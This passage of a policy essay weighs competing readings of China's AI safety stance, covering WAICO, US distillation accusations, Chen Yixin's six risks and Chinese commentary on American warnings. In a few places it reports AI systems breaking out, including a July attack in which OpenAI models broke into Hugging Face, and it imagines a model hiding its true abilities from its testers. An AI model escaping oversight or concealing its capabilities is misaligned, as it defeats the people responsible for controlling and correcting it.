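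The expert commentary is the most direct evidence that China uses AI safety to gain influence abroad, but it is one expert's explanation. A regulator who wants companies to accept new rules will naturally tell them that the rules are good for exports, whatever the reason for writing them.

Colville's argument about open-source AI is harder to answer, because pursuing influence there conflicts with reducing risk. Chinese industry associations have known for some time about the safety problems of open release, yet Xi promised at the November 2025 summit to deepen open-source cooperation with the world. Colville concluded that this promise made a reversal impossible, which is too strong, since governments can abandon diplomatic promises. But Beijing has since moved further in the same direction. In July 2026 the state planning agency and other departments issued a plan for international AI cooperation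 that included promoting open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### How well the texts fit

WAICO invites as many countries as possible, asks little of them, and holds its meetings in China, as one would expect if the Chinese government mainly wanted influence.

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The offer carried little risk for Beijing, given how Trump talked about global regulation at that summit. An organisation meant to control frontier AI would need very few members, but the United States would have to be one of them. China discusses AI risks with Washington in separate talks between the two governments.

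The Action Plan imposes only light duties. Most of its sentences begin "We need to" or "We encourage", without deadlines or any way to check compliance. China also promotes a principle that would make stricter duties harder to introduce. In October 2026 Guo called for respect for every country's digital sovereignty and its right to develop AI in a way that suits its own conditions, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*. Any agreement to restrict dangerous models would probably require inspections, and a government could cite that principle to refuse them.

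The organisation is also closely tied to China. Its headquarters is in Shanghai, its first summit was in Beijing, and the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and receives notices from states that accept it. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business magazine *Caixin*, described WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Such a push fits poorly with China's own Action Plan, which calls the UN the "main channel". Guterres did not seem to object, and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

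These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because other motives would produce some of the same features. Vague duties are normal in diplomacy, and the Bletchley Declaration imposed no duties either. A government that sincerely wanted to share AI with poorer countries would also seek many members and offer them training.

The small part that safety plays in the Action Plan and in WAICO's functions also counts against the influence reading. If Beijing were using safety to attract members, one would expect to see more of it there. The Iranian request for computing power suggests that at least some members came for the technology. Most of the evidence about WAICO therefore shows that China seeks influence through AI, which is a broader claim than that it seeks influence through AI safety.

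Supporters of this reading can reply that Beijing has two foreign audiences. It offers developing countries technology and a voice, and it talks to Western scientists and governments about risk, partly through CnAISDA, which represents China in contacts with foreign safety institutes. This version of the argument fits the record better, and the *Nature* article suggests that the appeal to Western audiences has had some success. But the argument does not explain safety language aimed at readers in China, such as the Party study materials of 2024.

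Xi's July 2026 speech also fits the two-audience account imperfectly. In front of the governments he was courting with training places, he asked for greater awareness of risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Developing countries were not pressing him for that. But he was repeating a stock phrase that committed China to nothing. He also criticised countries for stretching the idea of national security, which The Business Times took as a rebuke to Washington.

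### Ambition and sincerity together

Bilal Habib Qazi, a research analyst in Islamabad, described WAICO in Asia Times (2026) as fairly conventional great-power diplomacy, through which Beijing is building influence and the power to set standards where Washington used to lead. He added that this "does not make the initiative insincere", because many developing countries lack training and a say in the rules, and China's offer addresses that need even though it serves China's interests.

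States often seek prestige by pursuing goals they sincerely hold. Britain raised its standing by hosting the Bletchley summit, but that is no reason to think its ministers were indifferent to the risks of AI. A Chinese government that feared an accident in a foreign laboratory would also want to take part in writing the rules, because exclusion would leave it with less information and no say. China's long-standing worry about exclusion from AI governance is therefore compatible with both a sincere concern for safety and a desire for influence.

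This reply rebuts a bad argument against the concern reading, but it adds no evidence that China is concerned. WAICO would do little for a leadership frightened of frontier AI, since its known functions don't include testing and the United States is not a member. Apart from China's standing, it most clearly serves the goal of wider access to AI, which Beijing may sincerely want. Qazi proposes to judge it by whether the training places, cooperation centres and technology transfers appear over the next five years. That would be a fair test of China's promises to developing countries, but China could keep all of them without fearing AI.

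WAICO could still gain a safety role. China suggested in the Action Plan that countries build platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments, and an organisation that harmonises technical standards could take on that work. One of the Iranian officials said several members had welcomed the proposal for an ethics department.

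## The case that China uses AI safety to slow its rivals

The slow-rivals reading is that Beijing warns about the dangers of AI in the hope that American developers will slow down, which would give Chinese developers time to catch up. Such warnings might hold American developers back even though WAICO cannot, since it sets no limits on them and the United States has not joined it.

American critics often combine this accusation with the claims that a slowdown would help China and that China would sign a limit on AI and then break it. Neither claim, even if true, would show why Chinese officials talk about safety. China could benefit from a slowdown it did nothing to cause, and a government could sign an agreement in good faith and break it years later.

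### What China would gain from an American slowdown

President Trump has argued most loudly that restraint would help China. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. Trump said the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 14 September he wrote online of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes the post and a warning from Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, that under a moratorium "China will overlap us".

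Both men were describing an effect, and neither said that Beijing had started the calls for a slowdown. Trump was suspicious of people in his own country instead. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" and dismissed the American executives' warnings as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

In June, David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", argued against creating an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, "so really, every month counts."

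Critics answer that regulation doesn't decide the race. In *An open letter to David Sacks* (July 2026), Marcus accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that excessive American regulation was the reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* recommends that Washington protect its advantage in computing power and keep its technical secrets from Chinese spies. Both are reasonable replies to Sacks on regulation, but they leave open what would happen if American companies stopped training new models for several months.

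The argument has also been useful to people with money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives and investors promoted it, including Marc Andreessen, who used the prospect of a Chinese victory in an essay against safety regulation. Their financial interest doesn't make them wrong, since a long US pause that Chinese companies ignored would probably narrow the US lead, though by how much depends partly on how those companies have been catching up.

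### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without needing the stronger model's weights. Answers that include the reasoning steps are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. The technique is common and often legitimate, but American companies' terms of use forbid the kind of copying that American officials now attribute to China.

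On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models this way "at an industrial scale": DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.AI. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

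The agencies also said the companies avoided detection by buying access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and by spreading the work across many accounts and cloud providers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the recommended countermeasures, which include quietly giving suspected copiers worse answers or moving them to a less capable model.

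China called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that China also accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

The advisory is detailed, but at least one of its claims can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or confused the dates. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his American company xAI had also used OpenAI's outputs in training.

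Beijing's role matters more for judging its motives. The agencies wrote that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying the government ordered it. A company has an obvious commercial reason to copy a better product cheaply, whatever its government says about safety.

Distillation makes a short American pause more attractive to China and a long one less attractive. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and stop training new models for six months, but keep selling their existing ones. If Chinese developers continue at their usual speed, the American lead shrinks to two months. If they move at half speed because they have no newer American models to copy, it shrinks only to five months. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. If the agencies are right, the Chinese companies need American developers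 to keep releasing better models, and a government that understood this would not want a long halt.

A Lawfare critique of the race metaphor starts from the same fact, that competitors rapidly copy and distil AI knowledge. It argues that the race has no finish line, so it makes little sense to talk of winning at all costs. That weakens Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins everything, but not the narrower claim that a pause would let China catch up for a time.

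### Whether China would keep an agreement

Sacks raised a separate objection in a September 2026 Fox News interview, which the Associated Press quoted. He said the United States had been able to check Soviet compliance on nuclear weapons but could not check whether China was honouring a commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, so agreeing to a limit would "hand the whole ball game to China".

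It is hard to verify what a data centre is being used for. Satellites can photograph one, as they can a missile silo, but the picture won't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would probably need access to the building or its records to find out, and neither government would grant that lightly.

But the objection would apply even if China were sincere. Chinese leaders who were frightened of AI might still cheat because they expected the Americans to cheat, and they would have just as much trouble checking American promises. The objection matters less for modest agreements. A country that promises to report dangerous AI incidents and then keeps quiet gains much less than one that promises to stop training a model and secretly carries on.

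Sacks's other statements fit poorly with the idea that China wants to lure the United States into a limit by signing an agreement and then cheating on it. On 13 September he wrote that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, and he told Fox News that Beijing had "already rejected" a slowdown. That month he instead questioned the motives of the American laboratories, which he suspected of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors.

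He was also open to some kinds of talks with China. In May, before Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing, he said it was worthwhile to explore common interests and thought the two countries might agree on cyber standards. He cited a precedent from late 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*).

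### Who accuses Beijing of seeking a slowdown

The accusation was most open in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the AI industry, invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to join American scientists in discussing AI's "existential threat". Stoll linked both men to the Communist Party in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire. The article's subheading called China "desperate to use the left" to set America back.

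Other critics had different objections. Fox News reported the view that Sanders's policies would slow the building of infrastructure that America needed to stay ahead. Senator Dave McCormick told Fox that he objected to cooperation because of China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote, according to Responsible Statecraft, that the real threat was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". His concern about who writes the rules is closer to the influence reading.

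Sanders replied that if Trump could meet with Xi, scientists from the two countries could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The two scientists' links to the Chinese state are real, but they are weak evidence of a plan to slow America. A *Washington Post* editorial that opposed Sanders's approach, quoted by the newsletter Pekingnology, described them as arguing that the United Nations should help create guardrails. Chinese diplomats have long wanted the UN to have that role, which is very different from demanding that American companies stop.

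Congressional Republicans and some think tanks have looked for harder evidence in the fight over American data centres. In June 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on alleged propaganda by China, Russia and Iran to hinder American AI. That month the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, warned in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) that some nations would use "deceptive means" to stop rivals from building AI.

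The think tank was drawing on an OpenAI investigation, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned and that probably came from China. One group used Chinese prompts to generate English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts then posted this material on X. The group's operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to a network that spread false stories about stolen ChatGPT data.

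OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread, and most of the posts it found drew little or no response. In August X reported a similar campaign. It had identified 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations, and about 200 of them were posting about AI and energy, according to Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. OpenAI and X's owner, Musk, both have a commercial interest in discrediting opposition to data centres, though OpenAI called the debate legitimate and the effect small.

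Other allegations concern funding. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) reviewed reports about a billionaire who funds fringe American groups that have recently turned against data centres. Masley describes the billionaire as aligned with the Communist Party, and accepts that these groups helped to block projects in one or two places, with the support of many angry residents. But he thinks ordinary local opposition is far greater than any foreign effort. He notes that opposition among registered voters to a data centre near their homes rose from about half to 71% between August 2025 and May 2026.

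The covert posts are still the best evidence that someone working for Chinese officials wanted to obstruct American AI. Posts from fake American accounts wouldn't win China prestige, so the influence reading can't explain them. But the posts OpenAI described were about household bills, tariffs and data theft, and it reported none about AI escaping human control or helping terrorists build weapons. If Beijing saw fear of catastrophe as a good way to slow American developers, its covert operators would probably have tried it.

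### What a government with this aim would say

No document or defector has revealed a Chinese plan to slow rivals through AI safety, so the case has to rest on China's incentives, which are strong. American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese developers, so they badly need time. Chinese officials lose nothing by warning about AI's dangers, and Beijing could ignore any restraint that Americans adopted in response. There is also a precedent for covert attacks on a rival industry. According to OpenAI, a Chinese network used fake accounts in 2022 to attack an Australian company's plan to process rare earths in Texas, when Beijing had made the industry a national priority.

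In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States "first demonstrates" that safety rules work on its own AI companies. The post gives this reading some support. A government that wanted the Americans to restrain themselves first would say something like this, but so would one that feared American rules would apply only to China.

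If the main purpose of China's AI safety effort were to slow America, Chinese officials would direct their most frightening warnings, in English, at American voters, legislators and researchers. They would praise American calls for a pause. They would say much less at home, where alarming their own engineers would serve no purpose, and they would avoid rules that delayed Chinese companies or cost them money.

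The language differs by audience in at least one case. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name, also given by the Carnegie Endowment, puts development first. Whoever chose the English name evidently thought foreigners would prefer to hear about safety. This fits the slow-rivals reading, but it fits the influence reading equally well, because a safety institute needs a name that foreign safety institutes will recognise.

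Most of the other evidence suggests that China is not running a campaign to frighten Americans. Ding argued for speed as well as safety in his remark about brakes, and the Party wrote the warnings in its 2024 study materials in Chinese, for its own officials. Zeng's signature on the 2023 pause letter fits such a campaign better, but many Western scientists signed it too, and nothing shows that the government asked him to sign.

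China also imposes rules on its own developers. According to the China Media Project, one standard requires them to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. This makes work for Chinese companies and does nothing to slow American ones. But the standard's first priority is the regime's political security, so it is better evidence for the political-control reading than for a fear of catastrophe.

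On catastrophic risk, a defender of the slow-rivals reading can point out that China asks less of its companies. The TC260 framework is only guidance. Of ten leading Chinese developers, only five reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. This evidence fits a government that warns foreigners about dangers it lets its own companies neglect, but it also fits one that worries a little about those dangers and much more about falling behind.

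Beijing's response to the slowdown proposal is harder to reconcile with a plan to slow America. When the heads of leading American companies called for slower development in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering". This response isn't conclusive, because Amodei's version would have kept the chip controls on China, and Chinese officials might have welcomed an American slowdown without that condition. But if China had spent three years trying to slow America, it could have praised the idea and objected only to the controls.

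China may not think the American lead in frontier AI is worth much effort to stop. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, or they would be far more alarmed that American models could be a year or two ahead of theirs. The claim is too broad for scientists such as Yao and Gao, but it fits a government that promotes cheap open models and AI in industry. Such a government would value a pause by American labs less than access to advanced technology, which Chinese diplomats have openly demanded since at least 2023.

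## The case that China fears political disorder more than runaway AI

Analysts who favour the political-control reading think Chinese leaders fear what people will do with AI much more than what an AI system might do by itself. On this reading, the leaders' main fear is what citizens might come to believe and organise.

Chan makes this case in the September 2026 essay in which he noted Chinese leaders' silence about extinction. He writes that policymakers in Beijing don't want AI to produce deepfakes of political leaders or say the "wrong" things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. They worry that chatbots will make users psychologically dependent or endanger children, and that AI could set off unrest or even a mass movement "powerful enough to topple the Communist Party". Officials seem to think rapid AI self-improvement is far off, whereas a deepfake of a leader could circulate tomorrow.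 Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown when they see no crisis coming.

Chan allows two exceptions. The larger is cybersecurity. Officials warned early in 2026 that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, could leak data. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. An American security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly break into accounts on WeChat, the messaging platform with 1.4 billion monthly users. The other is runaway AI. Chinese state media widely covered the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" the same month. Most of these alarms were about American models or firms, so fear of American power explains them about as well as fear of the technology.

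In a related argument for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Channing Lee wrote on 29 September that the Chinese debate is between control and speed rather than safety and speed. Someone worried about safety may conclude that a model is too dangerous to build, but someone worried mainly about control has no reason to slow down as long as the state can supervise the model once it exists. Xi's own instructions fit this account. At the Politburo's April 2025 study session, he called for AI to develop in a "healthy and orderly" way, but also told officials to mobilise resources nationwide and put applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

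Lily Kuo's report, republished by The Straits Times, helps to explain why officials might trust their own supervision. According to the summary in NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, she cites the Party's record of controlling the internet, which many people once expected to weaken the authorities, and of locking down entire cities and tracking millions of residents during the pandemic.

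The pandemic is a less reassuring precedent than China's leaders may think. The government dropped its strict controls in December 2022, after protests in several cities and with infections already spreading. Leaders might conclude that even a very strong state can't contain some things, and that trying to contain them can provoke protests.

### What the chatbot tests look for

The China Media Project published the sharpest version of the political-control argument in July 2025, when Colville challenged Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's claim that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville examined sample questions sold as a supplement to the internet regulator's standards on AI *anquan*. A body that played a key role in drafting the standards had helped write the questions. They test whether a model will identify human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, the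 democratisation of Taiwan as undermining national unity, and academic research or public art as possible forms of extremism.

He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and answered that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, but its model also wrote that there was "no such thing" as a democratisation process in Taiwan.

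Nobody seriously doubts the result, though the test put only a handful of questions to three chatbots. It is less clear what the result implies about motives. A standard for public chatbots would deal mostly with what chatbots say even if its drafters greatly feared biological weapons, and Colville accepts that the standards also protect users and partly match international ones. Kuo's reporting offers stronger evidence about motives. No law requires developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Regulators could add such a test to the registration process, as Ng noted, but they have used that process to ask about Taiwan.

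### Chen Yixin's six risks

The fullest statement of these priorities by a senior official is an essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, with a title about building an AI *anquan* barrier. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reproduces his six risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) described the essay in English for foreign readers three days after it appeared. The table follows Chen's order.

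| Chen's risk | What he told Chinese readers | What China Daily kept or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI text and automated accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive war" | Kept the threat to political, institutional and ideological security; dropped "cognitive war" |
| 2. Cyberattack | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage of fully automated attack and defence | Kept the danger to infrastructure; named no model |
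| 3. Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies harvest data, Chinese users feed secrets to foreign AI, and outsiders can take over open-source agents | Kept the first two; dropped the agents |
| 4. Technological monopoly | Certain countries use blacklists, export controls and closed systems to hold others back | Kept the complaint about restrictions; dropped the blacklists |
| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, and laws that lag behind | Kept only the lag in laws, ethics and governance |
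| 6. Warfare | AI has moved from a supporting to a key role, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran | Kept the general point; dropped the example |

Chen mentions loss of control only in the third risk, where he warns that an intruder could remotely seize an agent's permission to manage a device. He comes closest to the fear of runaway systems in the fifth, where he writes that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible.

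The first remedy in UDN's list of Chen's proposals is to "uphold the Party's overall leadership", which includes the principles that the Party manages the internet and data. He then calls for better coordination between departments, a platform to monitor AI risks and issue warnings, faster research on chips and core software, new laws, public mobilisation and, last, international cooperation. No item deals specifically with keeping an advanced system from escaping its operators, though the monitoring platform and the research he wants on emerging technologies could serve that purpose.

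*China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, treated the order as a ranking and put "hostile forces" at the top of Beijing's concerns. It concluded that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

Chen's job explains part of this. His ministry oversees the secret police (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), and he lists subversion first even when the subject isn't AI. In April 2026 he named six threats to the country in the Party journal *Qiushi*. Foreign-backed subversion came first and the technology contest between great powers came last, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen,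 2026), an English translation of the essay, opens by calling vigilance in stable times a major principle of Party rule, a belief that would lead a minister to write about threats every year.

His emphasis has also shifted. In an earlier essay for the internet regulator's magazine, he called online rumours the most prevalent hazard (Liu, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*). In September 2025, he called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). Whether a danger comes second or third in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how seriously he takes it.

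Chen's omission of runaway AI is harder to attribute to his job. He wrote at length about lagging laws, biased algorithms and the balance of the global AI industry, none of which is a spy chief's particular responsibility. He could have added runaway AI as a seventh risk, and Chinese state media had covered the Hugging Face attack for weeks that year.

### What officials tell foreigners

If the political-control reading is right, officials should be franker with domestic audiences about threats to the Party and talk more about humanity when they address foreigners, but the record only partly fits this pattern.

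China Daily reported Chen's first worry, quoting him on the "direct threat" to political, institutional and ideological security. An editor trying to reassure foreigners about censorship would not have chosen that quote. But while the paper told foreign readers that Chen wanted departments to coordinate and monitor risks, it left out that he wanted Party leadership before either.

In the Chinese text of his 2023 initiative, Xi asks countries to oppose using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's "social system and social order". This is very close to Chen's first risk, but Chen wrote about hostile forces attacking "us", while Xi's diplomats offered every government the same protection. A small country worried about foreign disinformation could support the clause without thinking about the Communist Party, but it would also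 be supporting a rule that treats foreign criticism of a one-party system as something close to an attack.

The foreign and domestic texts differ on runaway AI. Zhang asked for a stop button at the UN, and Xi called for human control in his initiative. Chen, writing for officials and the companies they regulate, did neither. Someone comparing only these texts would conclude that China voices the fear of losing control mostly for foreign audiences.

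The message to Chinese readers can also be more alarming than the one to foreigners. On 14 September, the day after Chen published his six dangers for Chinese readers, the Foreign Ministry told foreign reporters that "fearmongering" and confrontation would only hamper global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*.

### Other texts for readers in China

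*China Cyberspace* returned to the subject in November 2026 with *源清流清乾坤朗*, an unsigned commentary on managing the online "ecosystem" that marked a year since the Politburo's study session on it. The commentary says AI gives the state both new tools and new tests, and in the same paragraph warns of content that spreads explosively, "covert mobilisation" and precisely targeted infiltration. It lists the Party's centralised leadership first among its methods. It also quotes Xi on fraud, pornography and violence, which ordinary users dislike as much as officials do, so the concern with order isn't purely about power.

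This commentary and Chen's essay agree, but they appeared in the same magazine, and an official of the agency that publishes it gave a different picture. On 1 September, twelve days before Chen's essay appeared, Wang Lihong, a deputy director in the Cyberspace Administration, described five AI risks to the state broadcaster at a press conference for China's national cybersecurity week. 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, gives her list in this order: technical weaknesses that make AI output unreliable; leaps in model ability that overturn established ideas of security, so that "extreme loss-of-control risks" are appearing; fast-changing applications; misuse that harms social order and ethics; and foreign technological hegemony.

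Wang's list is the best evidence against the political-control reading. She belongs to the agency that censors the Chinese internet and was speaking in Chinese to a domestic audience during a public information campaign, yet she put loss of control two places above social order. According to Chan, she pointed to the American incidents in which AI systems had broken out. But she is a deputy director of a bureau, while Chen is a minister, and a short list at a press conference is not a binding commitment.

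Earlier texts for domestic readers show the same mixture. The Third Plenum's call for AI oversight concerned public safety. Sheehan told the China Media Project that it was the first direct reference to AI safety in such a senior Party document. In July 2026 *Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua publishes for the Party's Propaganda Department, introduced a commentary on AI risk by naming technical ethics, data security and regulation, but not rebellion or rogue AI.

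A 2025 paper from the Central Party School, where the Party trains its senior officials, goes much further. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student there, asks what an AI "Chernobyl accident" would be and how to prevent one. He complains that existing research treats AI as an ordinary problem of social risk management and neglects who causes the danger and how far its effects reach into the future. He wants safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, spare capacity for when systems fail, and more transparent algorithms. A student's paper isn't evidence of what the Politburo thinks, but his complaint does suggest that the social-order view was the usual one among Chinese scholars in 2025, and that someone inside a Party institution could openly call it too narrow.

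### Whether one fear leaves room for the other

Chernobyl is a good comparison for a Party audience because the accident was both a technical and a political disaster. The Soviet Communist Party lost power five years later. Leaders who study that history can fear both an accident and the loss of their rule.

Political priorities therefore don't exclude concern about catastrophe, and in cybersecurity the two already overlap. An AI-driven attack on the power grid would kill people and embarrass the government. Kuo reported that officials had issued guidelines on rogue AI agents and drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code. Beijing first built this kind of supervision for speech, and the law would extend it to a large-scale danger.

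Fear of political disorder and fear of runaway AI conflict over who may work on AI safety. Chinese charity law requires all charitable work to proceed under Party leadership, and the state wants private donors to pay for services it approves of, without building independent organisations that could set their own agenda. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that this is one reason independent AI safety groups in China have "basically no money". While living in Beijing, its author met talented people who wanted to work on safety full-time but could not make a living from it. A leadership that put preventing an AI catastrophe first would have good reason to make an exception for them. The article also reports that technical safety research keeps growing, with the state left to lead it, so Party limits on civil society restrict the work without stopping it.

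Political control also makes the evidence less reliable. Chan relies partly on the fact that Chinese leaders and company founders don't warn of extinction, but *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent". A founder who depends on the state for permission to release a model may keep his fears to himself. But Yao and Zeng have talked about human extinction for years, in public and without apparent punishment, so the subject itself is not forbidden, though a Chinese founder probably can't accuse the government of ignoring it.

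### Whose control

In Yao and Zeng's technical sense, "human control" means that the people running an AI system can understand, correct and stop it. Chen's principles about the internet and data are about which people should be in charge, and Sheehan found that the Party's stock word "controllable" long referred to national control of technology. Chen opens his essay with an instruction from Xi, printed in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), to "firmly hold the initiative" in AI development and governance. That instruction concerns China's position relative to other countries, not human control over machines.

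Suppose a dissident in China downloads an open-weight model, removes its filters and has it write leaflets. Safety researchers would say the model was under human control because it does exactly what a person tells it to do, but the Ministry of State Security would disagree. Then suppose a different model gives the approved answer to all 2,000 questions in a developer's test bank while concealing its real abilities from the engineers who test it. That model would pass the political test even though its makers had unknowingly lost control of it.

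Content rules do nothing to stop an AI from escaping human control, and research on that problem does little to prevent politically disruptive output. Officials can sincerely want both kinds of control and still spend nearly all their effort on one. We therefore can't tell from the calls for control in Xi's speeches which danger he fears more. A foreign negotiator would learn more by asking Chinese officials how they would detect a runaway model than by asking them to repeat those calls.

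Some Western researchers would object to the first kind of control altogether. Colville cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who says one catastrophic risk of AI is that it could help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. By that definition, a Chinese state that fully achieved its political aims would have caused one of the disasters that safety researchers want to prevent.

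A leadership determined to keep control would also behave differently from Western governments in an emergency. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer said a major security incident might make Beijing restrict the open-weight models it now promotes. Based on Beijing's handling of Covid-19, she expected it to close itself off and not share what had happened. Beijing could therefore really fear a runaway system and still leave other governments to learn about an accident from its effects, even with the US–China incident channel in place.

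## How Chinese analysts read American safety concerns and explain China's own

Many Chinese analysts doubt that American warnings about AI are sincere, and their arguments are much like those American critics make about China. Others think both countries face the same dangers and should manage them together.

### Safety talk as containment

On 10 September 2026 Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Three days later, after Amodei had urged slower development, a Global Times editorial called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the editorial accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI and shut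 China out of global governance. But the editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so it was not denying the danger.

Global Times then quoted eight Chinese experts across three reports: Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), Qi Xijia's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), and an unsigned investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

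| Expert | Post | Explanation of American behaviour | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin Qiang | Center for American Studies, Fudan University | Washington's fear of being caught is pushing safety aside | Chen Qingrui |
| Ma Jihua | Technology industry analyst | Companies want rivals to slow down while they keep running | Qi Xijia |
| Li Yong | China Association of International Trade | Safety is a face-saving excuse for investments that have not bought a decisive lead | Qi Xijia |
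| Zhou Mi | Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation | Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others | Qi Xijia |
| Zhang Xiaorong | Cutting-Edge Technology Research Institute | The leaders want to turn a short lead into lasting barriers | Global Times |
| Liu Dian | China Institute, Fudan University | Large firms can afford audits and testing, and newcomers can't | Global Times |
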